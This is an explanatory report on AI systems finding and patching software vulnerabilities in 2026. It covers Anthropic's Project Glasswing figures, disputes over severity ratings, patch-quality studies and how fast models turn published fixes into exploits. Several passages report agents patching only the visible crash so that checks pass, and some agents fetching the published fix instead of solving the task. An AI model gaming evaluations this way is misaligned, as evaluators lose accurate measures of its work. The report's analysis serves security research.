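In Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects by 22 May 2026, and had rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They tried to reproduce each flaw and rated its severity again. Anthropic reports that, of the 1,752, 1,587 (90.6%) were valid and 1,094 (62.4%) were of high or critical severity.

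About one in eleven of the flaws the model reported was not real. Its severity ratings were much less reliable. Of the 1,587 real flaws, the firms downgraded 493 (31%) to medium or low.

Anthropic then applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 findings, which gives about 3,870, and wrote that the model was on track to have found "nearly 3,900" serious vulnerabilities in open-source code. The firms had confirmed 1,094 of these. The other 2,780 or so are an estimate for the 4,450 findings that nobody had checked yet.

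The estimate is good only if the unchecked findings resemble the checked ones. If the 1,752 checked findings were a random sample, chance would put the total off by little more than a hundred. But Anthropic doesn't explain how they were chosen. If the firms began with the findings that looked clearest or most dangerous, a smaller share of the rest would hold up. If that share were 40%, for example, the total would be about 2,900. That would be a smaller achievement, but still a great many serious flaws.

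The 62.4% also can't be applied to the 16,817 findings that the model rated medium or low, or to the more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities that Anthropic's partners found in their own software. Anthropic gives only examples of the partners' results. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its team considered the rate of false alarms better than that of human testers, but Anthropic reports neither rate.

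Some of the findings were severe. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, and built an exploit that could forge certificates. An attacker could have used it to set up a fake bank website that looked legitimate. An exploit like this is better evidence of severity than a rating because it shows what an attacker would gain.

### What VulnCheck found in the ledger

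Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the findings it has reported or intends to report. Most entries show little more than a cryptographic fingerprint until the disclosure period ends. In September, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted 2,736 entries, of which 245 had been withdrawn and 202 fixed (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). He took the fact that withdrawals outnumbered fixes as a reason to doubt Anthropic's true-positive rate, which was then 91.4%.

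The comparison doesn't show that more findings were false than real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a withdrawn entry as one that is no longer active, perhaps because the company retracted the finding or because it repeated a known issue. Editing a finding's details can also produce a new fingerprint and a new entry, and the old entry then counts as withdrawn even though the flaw is real. Fixes also take time. Even if all 245 withdrawn entries had been false alarms, they would have made up 9% of the ledger. But another 2,096 findings had gone to maintainers and were not yet marked as fixed, and some of those could still turn out to be false.

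Garrity's figures on severity are harder to dismiss. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Most maintainer ratings come from published security advisories, so the comparison leaves out findings that maintainers saw no need to publish an advisory for. The gap may well be wider across all findings.

He also found that developers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. An earlier post, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026), gives the example of an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic's report. The 18 flaws were real and might have been serious, but reporting them protected nobody. The longer a finding goes unchecked, the more likely developers are to have patched the flaw before it is reported.

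Anthropic's records were inconsistent. Its summary listed 421 patched findings, but the ledger showed 202. Its separate list of CVEs had 70 entries, while the main ledger had 82. Garrity suspected that an AI had helped compile the ledger and that people had not reviewed it enough. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, so delayed updates may explain some of the differences.

### The figures in November

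By 2 November the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 6,009 (94.2%) valid, according to the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) publishes with the ledger. The May figure of 90.6% covered only findings that the model had rated high or critical, while the newer one covers findings of every severity from several Claude models, so the increase doesn't show that accuracy has risen.

Anthropic's definition of a true positive is also broad. It includes real bugs that someone had already reported, and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix because they fall outside what the project tries to protect against or are in code that an attacker can't normally reach. The rate is therefore useful for judging whether reports are true, less useful for judging whether they describe security flaws that matter, and no use for judging whether they are new. Anthropic calls the number of true positives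 only "one proxy for impact" and considers the number of patches more reliable, though slower to appear.

The 94.2% also doesn't describe what maintainers receive, because the firms had checked only 1,862 of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic had sent the other 3,225, or 63%, directly to maintainers, in some cases at their request, and it warns that these may include false positives. The totals reflect a correction in which Anthropic lowered several of its October figures after discovering that many of the findings it had reported were duplicates of one another.

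The dashboard shows a much larger number at the top, 37,966 candidates. A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw, counted before anyone checks it. The firms had reviewed only about one in six, so 37,966 is not the number of vulnerabilities Claude has found, and dividing the number of patches by it would not give a valid success rate.

### Why severity ratings differ

The dashboard also compares Claude's severity ratings with those of the firms for 1,868 findings:

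| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical (302) | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High (1,128) | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium (404) | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low (34) | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Claude's and the firms' severity ratings agree exactly in 88% of cases. When they differ, the firm's rating is lower three times out of four. Claude's critical ratings are the least reliable, since the firms accepted only 170 of 302.

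On these figures, the firms kept 96% of the findings Claude rated high or critical in those two categories, compared with only 69% of the valid ones in May. Claude's judgement may have improved, but much of the change is probably due to which findings the table includes. It covers only findings on the ledger, which Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and the company gives priority to serious ones. A finding that a firm had downgraded to medium or low would be less likely to reach the ledger, so many of the disagreements may be missing from the table.

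The larger gap is between Claude's ratings and the maintainers'. Anthropic attributes it to each project's own rules, which Claude can't see when it rates a flaw. One project may call a flaw critical while another calls it low. Ratings vary even within one type of flaw. On the dashboard, writes outside the permitted memory range are rated anywhere from low, in the network analyser Wireshark, to critical, in the remote-desktop program FreeRDP. A maintainer knows which parts of a program face the internet, which settings people actually use and which inputs come only from trusted users. The outside firms know some of this, which Anthropic says is why their ratings tend to be lower than Claude's.

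Finders and maintainers also have opposite incentives. A finder gains more credit from a critical flaw than from a minor one, and Stenberg says researchers basically never understate a problem. For maintainers, each vulnerability they accept means an advisory, a CVE and work for everyone who uses the program. Stenberg admits that curl's flood of reports has made him want to reject more of them, on the ground that they don't hurt any real user. Maintainers can also be wrong about how people use their software, since curl runs in an estimated thirty billion installations and its developers know nothing about most of them.

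Maintainers' ratings are still the better guide on the whole. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer when they disagree, with exceptions such as credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw. Garrity wants the company to also publish the measurements behind each rating, such as those used in CVSS, the standard formula for scoring severity. That would show whether Claude tends to overestimate how easily an attacker can reach a flaw or how much damage would follow. It wouldn't produce agreement with every project, because curl's developers don't believe in CVSS scores and use only four broad levels.

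### "Trust us"

Bruce Schneier's objection goes further than Garrity's. In June, Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* but wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" that he didn't understand, since developers had patched almost none of the flaws. He thought it was a big problem that Anthropic refused to release details and asked for trust instead. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, but as a reader replied beneath the post, nobody could establish whether it was without the missing data.

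Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, and many of the findings were only weeks old. The company has since published details of about a hundred flaws, with CVE numbers that anyone can look up.

But Anthropic could explain how the findings were checked without identifying any program with unpatched flaws. It could describe how it selected the 1,752 findings, publish the firms' reasons for rejecting 165 of them, or report how many valid findings were duplicates or outside a project's security rules. The confirmed cases show that the model finds real and sometimes severe flaws, but until Anthropic releases such details, the totals rest on the word of the company and the firms it engaged.

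### Checking reports before maintainers see them

GitHub and its owner Microsoft instead tried having the finder do most of the triage. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects, including ImageMagick and the networking library Netty.

According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft security model scanned the code and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed by hand that each remaining problem was real and worked out a specific fix before anyone contacted the maintainers. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 problems.

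If "thousands" means at least two thousand, at most one raw finding in twenty became a report. This share doesn't measure the model's true-positive rate, because findings could be dropped as duplicates or as too minor, as well as for being false. The count of 55 fixes may not be final, since the maintainers may still have been working on the other reports. But it shows that more than half of the reports described something the maintainers thought worth changing.

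The checking took the team about two days per project. That is roughly one working hour for each report they sent if one researcher worked through those days, or seven if all seven did, including time spent on findings they rejected. An ImageMagick maintainer said that reading and understanding a security report had usually taken 30 minutes to an hour. At half an hour each, two thousand raw findings would have taken the six projects a thousand hours to read and understand, before any repairs.

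Microsoft used the same system, codenamed MDASH, on the Linux kernel. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) lists 59 reports, 38 accepted fixes and 33 CVEs, so at least five fixes had no CVE unless some CVEs covered more than one fix. The researchers also demonstrated eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of a machine, so the evidence that those flaws were serious doesn't depend on a model's opinion.

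Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, uses a more elaborate filter. Its internal tool has scanned tens of millions of lines of code in ten months and produced tens of thousands of findings. According to Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*, several agents assess each suspected flaw, using settings that vary their reasoning, and another agent combines their assessments into a verdict. Mandiant's consultants then try to reproduce every flaw the agents confirm and discard those they can't. During an investigation into stolen company code, this process yielded more than 100 verified flaws in two days. The article describes these flaws as "high-severity", although its headline uses "critical".

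The tool's findings have led to only 12 CVEs so far, with another dozen flaws going through disclosure. The CVE catalogue mainly covers software that other people use, and a flaw in a company's private code will usually never appear there, so the low count doesn't mean that nearly all of the tens of thousands of findings were false. The share of agent-confirmed flaws in real code that the consultants reject would be more useful, but the article doesn't give it. Mandiant also measures the tool on vulnerable programs written specially to prevent the models from recalling published answers, but the article doesn't give those scores either.

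## Can AI write security patches that work?

AI tools often supply a proposed patch with a vulnerability report. Daniel Stenberg of curl wrote in May 2026 that these patches usually did not fix the flaw completely. Two months later, Google said that models were drafting fixes for most of Chrome's vulnerabilities. Published success rates range from about 25% to nearly 100%, mainly because researchers disagree about what a patch must do to count as successful.

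### What counts as a working patch

A working patch removes the cause of a flaw, so that an attacker cannot exploit it by another route. It also preserves the program's normal behaviour, and maintainers are willing to keep it in their code.

Suppose the recipe program from the first section can also combine two recipes on one card. Someone reports a crash caused by a file with 25 ingredients, and an agent makes the program refuse any file with more than 20. The reported file no longer crashes the program, and the project's tests all pass. But combining two recipes with 15 ingredients each still overruns the same space in memory, because the mistake is in the code that copies ingredients, which the patch didn't change.

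Blocking the proof of concept is weak evidence that a patch works, because the proof of concept is a single input that the agent knew in advance. The project's existing tests add little, since the program passed them while it was vulnerable. They can show that a patch has broken a feature, but only if a test for that feature already existed.

A patch can also fix a vulnerability but break other behaviour in the program. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites. A function that produces a range of values crashed because it mistook certain inputs for text. PHP's developers corrected the faulty check that decided what was text. A more defensive patch would return an error unless both inputs were text. It would stop the crash and pass PHP's older tests, but would also reject a number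 paired with a digit written as text, which PHP should accept. Only a test that the developers added with their fix distinguishes the two patches.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

In 2016, DARPA held the Cyber Grand Challenge, its first test of whether machines could both find and patch flaws, as Bajaj and colleagues recount. Its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025, added large language models. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on a patching system, describes the rules of the later contest. Each team built a system that had to run continuously without human help, on limited budgets for computing and language models. The organisers sent it open-source projects during the contest, and it earned points for discovering vulnerabilities and for patching them. They checked the patches by hand afterwards, so a patch had to do more than stop the crash and pass the tests.

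*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that security experts wrote 63 flaws for the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. Because the flaws were new, a model could not repeat a published fix. By DARPA's count, the finalists found 54 (86%) and patched 43 (68%). These figures combine all the teams' results, so they are higher than any single system's.

The systems also found 18 zero-days in the real software around the planted flaws. Bajaj and colleagues note that the teams relied more on traditional techniques at the start of the contest and used much more AI by the final. The result therefore supports combining the two, but doesn't show what language models could have done alone.

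Automatic checks can miss bad patches. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026), a study of the contest, also tested the general agent Claude Code on the planted flaws. Claude Code wrote 53 patches that passed every automatic check, but reviewers checking by hand found that 20 of them (38%) were wrong. One made an image conversion produce the wrong colours at the edges. In another case, patches relied on the length stated in a network message instead of the length the program had verified.

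The contest systems mostly did better. Reviewers accepted 83.8% of the patches from Team Atlanta, which won, and 79.2% of those from the security company Trail of Bits. All of Shellphish's patches were accepted, but the study suggests that this partly reflects strict filtering and which flaws the team patched. Shellphish's system fuzzed each repaired program for five minutes before submitting the patch. The more accurate systems generally tried several crashing inputs, fuzzed the repaired program, or had a language model criticise the patch.

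### How Chrome's developers get a fix

Google uses several agents to prepare fixes for Chrome, in a process separate from the harness that searches for flaws:

1. The system gathers the context of the reported flaw, and a fixing agent proposes several patches.
2. A critic agent judges which patch is best and prepares material to help a developer assess it.
3. The two agents revise the patch in a loop modelled on ordinary code review, checking that it works and follows the project's conventions.
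4. Test-writing agents write tests for the fix and make sure they run on the platforms and configurations Chrome supports.
5. A developer reviews the result.

Google says the fourth step can save a developer up to weeks of work. New tests are also better evidence than old ones because they can target the flaw directly. But if the agents share a misunderstanding of the flaw, the tests will contain the same mistake as the patch, and the developer will have to notice it.

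Google says AI-drafted fixes have dramatically increased the rate at which it repairs bugs, including the 1,072 security bugs fixed in Chrome versions 149 and 150. SecurityWeek attributes that total to the discovery harness and reports that Chrome had patched more than 1,800 bugs in 2026 by late July.

The 1,072 figure is the number of bugs fixed, not the number of patches written by AI. Google does not report how many AI drafts developers accepted unchanged, rewrote, or replaced with their own, or how many fixes later proved incomplete. Developers would probably not keep using drafts that were mostly worthless, but the total is compatible with a wide range of success rates.

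Google DeepMind's CodeMender can repair reported flaws and rewrite existing code to prevent a whole type of flaw. Popa and Flynn reported in October 2025 that it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. It used debuggers, fuzzers and other analysis tools to find the cause of a flaw and check its repairs, and human researchers reviewed each patch before submission. It also added automatic limits on memory access to parts of an image library, so that a missed length check alone would no longer allow an attack there. The figure of 72 includes only fixes that passed human review, so it does not show how often CodeMender fails.

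The same problem affects Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), which describes a project in which the company's engineers use OpenAI's models to repair open-source software. In the first week, they submitted 64 pull requests (proposed code changes) to 19 projects. That is a lot for one week, but maintainers may change or reject a pull request.

### What happens under stricter tests

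AI patching has improved quickly by the simplest measure, the success rate on tests. Meta (2025) cites an early Google system that fixed 15% of the crashes in its test. *AgenticRepair* (2026) reports a system that succeeded on 73% of 300 real flaws in the SEC-bench benchmark. On the same benchmark, Shen and colleagues measured a 97.3% success rate for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Shen and colleagues nonetheless doubt that the problem is nearly solved. Across three agents, about 25% of the patches closely resembled the developers' published fix. The models may have memorised these fixes in training, although some are obvious enough that a programmer might have written them without having seen them.

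Agents also tended to patch the place where the program crashed, which is not always where the mistake is. In 92 of the 300 tasks, the developers had repaired code outside the chain of functions running at the time of the crash. The Codex patches still changed a function in that chain in 64% of these cases. In mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, the mistake was in the code that translates programs, but the crash came when mruby ran the translated program. An agent added a check where the crash occurred. Similar operations could still crash, and other programs would run but silently give wrong answers.

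PatchBench makes it harder for a model to pass by patching the code near the crash or by recalling the published patch. Shen and colleagues chose 213 tasks in C and C++ where the repair belongs outside the chain of function calls leading to the crash. They moved each old flaw into a newer version of the same program and rewrote the surrounding code so that the published patch would no longer fit. They also checked every reference patch by hand, because developers' own security fixes sometimes miss the cause.

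The test of an agent's patch used fuzzers to create more inputs that trigger the flaw and many harmless ones. The patch had to stop the sanitizer errors on all the triggering inputs, produce the same output as the reference patch on the harmless ones, and pass the project's own tests.

On average, the 11 agents stopped the original crash in 83.1% of tasks but solved only 45.3%. The best three stopped it in more than 97% of tasks but solved only 57% to 59%. All 11 agents failed on 67 of the 213 tasks. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's score only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

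Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original crash but failed the stricter checks, 41 resembled the recipe patch in adding an incomplete check near the crash. Other agents changed the program's output or removed a useful feature. Buttercup, Trail of Bits' contest system, stopped one crash by deleting the part of a network-analysis program that extracts information about encrypted connections.

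Shen and colleagues examined the patches that had passed the strict checks and found that about 7% of those from Codex and from Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, left part of the cause in place. But these tasks are harder than average by design. In SEC-bench, fewer than a third of the flaws needed a repair somewhere other than where the program crashed, so Codex's 59% success rate on these tasks does not show how often it would succeed on ordinary vulnerabilities.

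The contest systems solved fewer tasks than the best general agents in this test. Atlantis solved 48.4%, even with a budget of up to $20 per task. Buttercup solved 42.7% and Team Theori's RoboDuck 29.6%, both using GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as Codex. Shen and colleagues think some of Atlantis's fixed procedures, designed to make up for weaker models, now restrict stronger ones. Buttercup and RoboDuck often failed because of problems in their own software. In the contest study, the leading contest systems had produced a smaller share of wrong patches than Claude Code, but that advantage did not carry over to newer models and a different set of flaws.

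### Tests written by the maintainers

Le and colleagues evaluated patches for 112 bugs from 84 projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust. They judged each patch by tests that the project's developers had added with the official fix. Passing these tests is closer to what maintainers want than just stopping a crash, but the tests can also reject a sound patch, for instance if it handles an invalid input differently from the official fix.

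| Claude model | Stopped the known crash | Passed the developers' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% |
| Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% |

About a third of Opus 4.7's patches that stopped a crash failed the developers' tests. Across the three models, the rate of complete repairs, which stop the crash and pass those tests, rose by 17 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for the rate of stopping crashes. Le and colleagues nevertheless describe complete repairs as improving much more slowly. The rate of stopping crashes had less room to rise, so these figures don't prove that models are improving faster at complete repairs, but they are evidence against the suggestion that models have only become better at hiding crashes.

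The information an agent receives also changes its score. When Le and colleagues told Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test each project, the share of C and C++ crashes it stopped rose from 72% to 92%. Its score on the developers' tests rose only from 28% to 36%, or two more bugs out of 25.

Some agents found existing fixes instead of working out their own. One used web search to fetch the published fix, and another found a closely related one in the project's history. A human programmer might reasonably do the same, but the test then doesn't measure how well an agent would patch a new flaw. The evaluation also recorded one correct fix as a failure because the agent had written its own test, which clashed with the developers' test file.

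These problems are common. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* that, of the 13 benchmarks and datasets Le and colleagues reviewed, all five built for agents failed to guard against at least one of nine known pitfalls.

### Do half of AI patches fail?

The most widely reported result of 2026 came from the password manager company 1Password. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested models on six serious flaws, including ones in Chrome, the Linux kernel and the mail server Exim. The acronym stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts With Embedded Defects".

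Developers disclosed all six flaws between late March and mid-May 2026, so the fixes were probably not in the models' training data. Each official fix involved several files, functions or paths through the code. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), Hoodlet said the team wanted flaws serious enough that defenders might turn to AI for a quick repair.

The researchers used OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Agents worked in one of three ways: a single attempt, repeated attempts with a validator, or free exploration. The researchers wrote nine prompts for each flaw, some of which contained incomplete or incorrect information. Twenty attempts at every combination produced 6,480 patches. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which the agent appeared to look for the official fix.

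| Outcome | Share of the remaining 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Removed the vulnerability and preserved normal behaviour | 26.0% |
| Removed the vulnerability but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left at least one way to exploit the vulnerability | 49.3% |
| Removed the vulnerability but added a new one | 2.3% |
| Left the vulnerability and added a new one | 2.2% |

(The first two figures come from 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), and the other three from TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*. They do not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.)

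About 54% of the patches therefore left users exposed to the old flaw, a new one or both. The headline that half of AI patches fail is accurate about security, but nearly three quarters failed if a patch must also preserve normal behaviour. More than a third of the patches in the first two rows were fragile. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, both models often wrote patches that altered suspicious characters before they reached an unsafe component. An attacker might find another way to reach that component, so a sound patch would have replaced it.

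These averages include attempts in which the researchers deliberately misled the model. When they gave it incorrect information about the cause or the repair, 15% of the patches were clean, compared with 31% when the information was correct. Incorrect information was clearly harmful, but it doesn't explain most of the failures.

### The dispute over the study

*Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Wheeler's guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, summarises a critical review that Trail of Bits published in September. Trail of Bits found that some prompts instructed agents to apply the wrong fix or not to test their work, and that the models ran at their default reasoning settings. It also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit supplied with the task. Both Trail of Bits and Wheeler point out that this figure greatly overstates the share of patches that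 were complete repairs.

Trail of Bits has a stake in the question, since the 1Password paper criticises two patches from Patch the Planet. Trail of Bits's objections to the prompts are still fair if the 26% is meant to show the best that models can do. 1Password replies that it wanted to reproduce conditions developers might face, but accepts that its constraints may have limited the results.

The study's thousands of attempts give a good estimate of how these two models handled these six flaws under these conditions, but six flaws are a small sample of the vulnerabilities that developers have to fix. According to 1Password, the share of clean patches varied considerably among the six, so a different selection could have produced a quite different average.

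The grading is another weakness. Both models graded every patch, and the researchers averaged their verdicts and examined disagreements by hand. This reduces the effect of a model favouring its own work but doesn't catch mistakes both models make. 1Password has published the patches, so others can check them. In *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, Hussain (2026) also criticises the paper for arithmetic errors and for overlooking earlier research. These are good reasons for caution, but they don't by themselves show that the success rate was too low.

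The study also lacks a comparison with people. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile blog post, notes that the paper describes human fixes for two programs and that both first attempts contained defects. Two cases are far too few to estimate how often people fail. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) provides a more direct comparison from a small pilot. People working without language models produced an effective patch in seven of 16 attempts, and people using them did so in eight of 16. A difference of one patch can't show whether the models helped, but people without the models also failed often in the pilot.

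The earlier finding that about 7% of human security fixes were incomplete is not comparable with 1Password's figures, because those fixes had passed a project's normal review, while 1Password counted every draft that a model produced. A fair comparison would include human drafts too, or only the AI patches that reviewers accepted.

### Why the results differ

Most of the disagreement disappears when the studies use the same definition of success:

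| Test | Stopped the known crash or exploit | Passed a stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% |
| Le and colleagues, Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% |
| Mierczuk and colleagues, both models | 86% | 26.0% |

(The 86% is from Trail of Bits' review and covers about half as many patches as the 26.0%. The stricter checks also differ from one another.)

The results in the middle column are all high, including those from the study known for its pessimism. Models can usually stop the particular failure they are shown, but they are much less reliable at fixing its cause without changing anything else.

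The choice of flaws probably explains much of the gap between 26% and about 60%. Wheeler considers AI especially good at fixes confined to one place in the code, and 1Password excluded flaws with such fixes from its set of six. Even a subtle flaw may need only a small repair. Bajaj and colleagues changed a single line to fix a Linux race condition that had survived four years of fuzzing. Chrome's 1,072 bugs no doubt include many that are simple to fix.

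Companies also report results for the patches they keep after selection, whereas the studies count every attempt. If 26% of patches for a flaw were clean and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of four patches was clean would be about 70%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that misdiagnoses a flaw once is likely to do so again. Still, a process like Chrome's, which generates several patches and keeps one, can succeed much more often than a single attempt.

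AI can write security patches that work only if the process includes a way to identify the good ones. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that judging a complex patch often requires at least as much understanding as writing one, so AI drafts might save an expert little time. Generating and automatically checking a patch cost them less than three dollars on average, but that figure excludes the work of confirming that the patch fixes the flaw completely. In response to the study, Anthropic recommended that developers verify patches by running the program instead of only inspecting the code, and that experts in the software make the final decision.

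## Do fixes reach users before attackers can use the flaws?

A good patch protects users only after they install it, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. They can compare the old and new versions of the program, see which lines changed and work out what was wrong. In the recipe program from the first section, the patch would add a check on the number of ingredients, which would make the flaw almost obvious.

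Users once had some time to update because exploiting flaws that already had a fix, known as N-days, was slow work that few people could do. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) point out that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the fix. In a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit. Xiao and colleagues tested how much of that time remains.

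### From patch to exploit in hours

Their first test used 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so anyone could see these fixes a median of 19 days before users received them. Six Claude models received the changed code, Mozilla's severity rating, and test versions from before and after the fix. They had no internet access and could not see Mozilla's private bug reports. Each model had three attempts to write a proof of concept that crashed only the unpatched version, and three more to turn it into an exploit that ran the model's own code.

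The second test used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel that Microsoft had fixed too recently for the models to have learned about them in training. Microsoft doesn't publish its source code, so the models had to compare compiled programs. An exploit counted if it gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

| | Firefox (18 fixes) | Windows (21 fixes) |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs of concept, Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 15 |
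| Proofs of concept, Mythos Preview | 14 | 18 |
| Time to Mythos Preview's first proof of concept | 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Working exploits, Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |
| Working exploits, Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |

Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight within about 12 hours. An attacker with the first exploit would have had it about 18 days before Mozilla released the fixed browser. The Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Large companies using Microsoft's Windows Autopatch update service typically take seven days to offer a patch to 90% of their machines, and do not force a restart until day 11.

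The model exploited only 44% of the Firefox flaws and 38% of the Windows ones, so Xiao and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that one person can now turn a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon. The times they report are for the fastest of three attempts at each flaw, and an attacker would have to run many attempts in parallel to match them. The Firefox exploits attacked only the JavaScript engine, not the whole browser, and the Windows exploits would work only for someone who could already run programs on the machine. A real attacker also has to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

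But an attacker doesn't need to exploit every patched flaw. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview wrote proofs of concept for 13 of those. It built a full exploit for one that Microsoft had rated "Exploitation Unlikely". A company that uses these ratings to decide which patches can wait may therefore delay fixing flaws that attackers can exploit.

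Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview gave defenders only limited time. Willison (2026), in *51 posts tagged “ai-security-research”*, quotes a September test by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3, a competing Chinese model, took full control of a program in 4% of attempts, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview. Earlier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, never succeeded. Anthropic had switched off its public models' safeguards for the test.

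### How an average can be minus seven days

Mandiant also tracks how quickly attackers exploit flaws. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) reports that the mean time to exploit has fallen to minus seven days. The measure counts from the day a patch becomes available, so an attack before the patch has a negative time. If attackers exploited one flaw 30 days before its patch, another four days after and a third five days after, the mean would be minus seven days even though two of the three attacks came after the patch.

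A few zero-days that attackers used for months could pull the average below zero, so the figure doesn't mean that attackers usually strike a week before a patch exists. The figure covers only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, which excludes most vulnerabilities. Czarniak does not estimate how much of the fall is due to AI.

Installing patches faster solves only part of the problem, because it can't protect people who are attacked before a patch exists. AI can help with those attacks too, as it apparently helped the criminals with the two-factor bypass. In a statement quoted by Willison, the security firm Calif said it used AI to find a flaw in the messaging app WeChat and write an exploit for it in about two days. Calif was doing research, but criminals can use the same approach.

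### The backlog

Maintainers also have to write the patches, and they are struggling to keep up. By 22 May 2026, about six weeks after announcing Project Glasswing, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects. It knew of patches for 97 of the flaws, or 6%. Maintainers had patched 75, or 14%, of an estimated 530 reported flaws of high or critical severity.

Anthropic offered three explanations. Most maintainers were still early in the 90 days they had to fix a flaw before it was published, some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic's reports were adding to the work of already overworked maintainers. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Companies repairing their own code moved faster, without having to wait for volunteers in other projects. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

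By September, the ledger that Garrity examined listed 202 findings as fixed, or 9% of those reported. Anthropic's dashboard gave a conflicting total of 421, which would be 18% of the same reports. Even using the higher figure, the number of reported flaws without a known fix had grown from about 1,500 in May to nearly 1,900.

The ledger records whether a project has fixed its code, but users still have to receive the new version, so neither figure measures how many users are safe. The ledger also held only about a tenth of the 26,153 findings that Anthropic claimed the models had made by then, because people had to check the rest first.

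### Why maintainers asked for slower disclosure

Several maintainers told Anthropic they were short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly to give them time to design patches. A maintainer who receives forty reports in a month may have to choose between rushing the fixes and letting disclosure deadlines pass. Slower reporting avoids that choice, but it leaves each flaw unpatched for longer, and someone else may find it first.

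The maintainer of rclone, a tool for copying files to online storage, wrote in August that his project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in the previous month. About three quarters contained something that needed attention. Getting a CVE number through GitHub was taking three to four weeks instead of two or three days, so he had to publish fixes without one.

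Larger projects are also struggling with the volume of security reports. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. The database PostgreSQL released its new version two months later than usual in 2026, and Willison attributes the delay mainly to AI-reported vulnerabilities.

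### The PHP emergency

*PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026), an account by researchers at the security company Wiz, reports that PHP runs about 70% of websites. In October 2026, PHP's developers released an emergency fix for two critical flaws that could let a stranger run code on a web server. In both, PHP kept using unreliable data in memory after an error.

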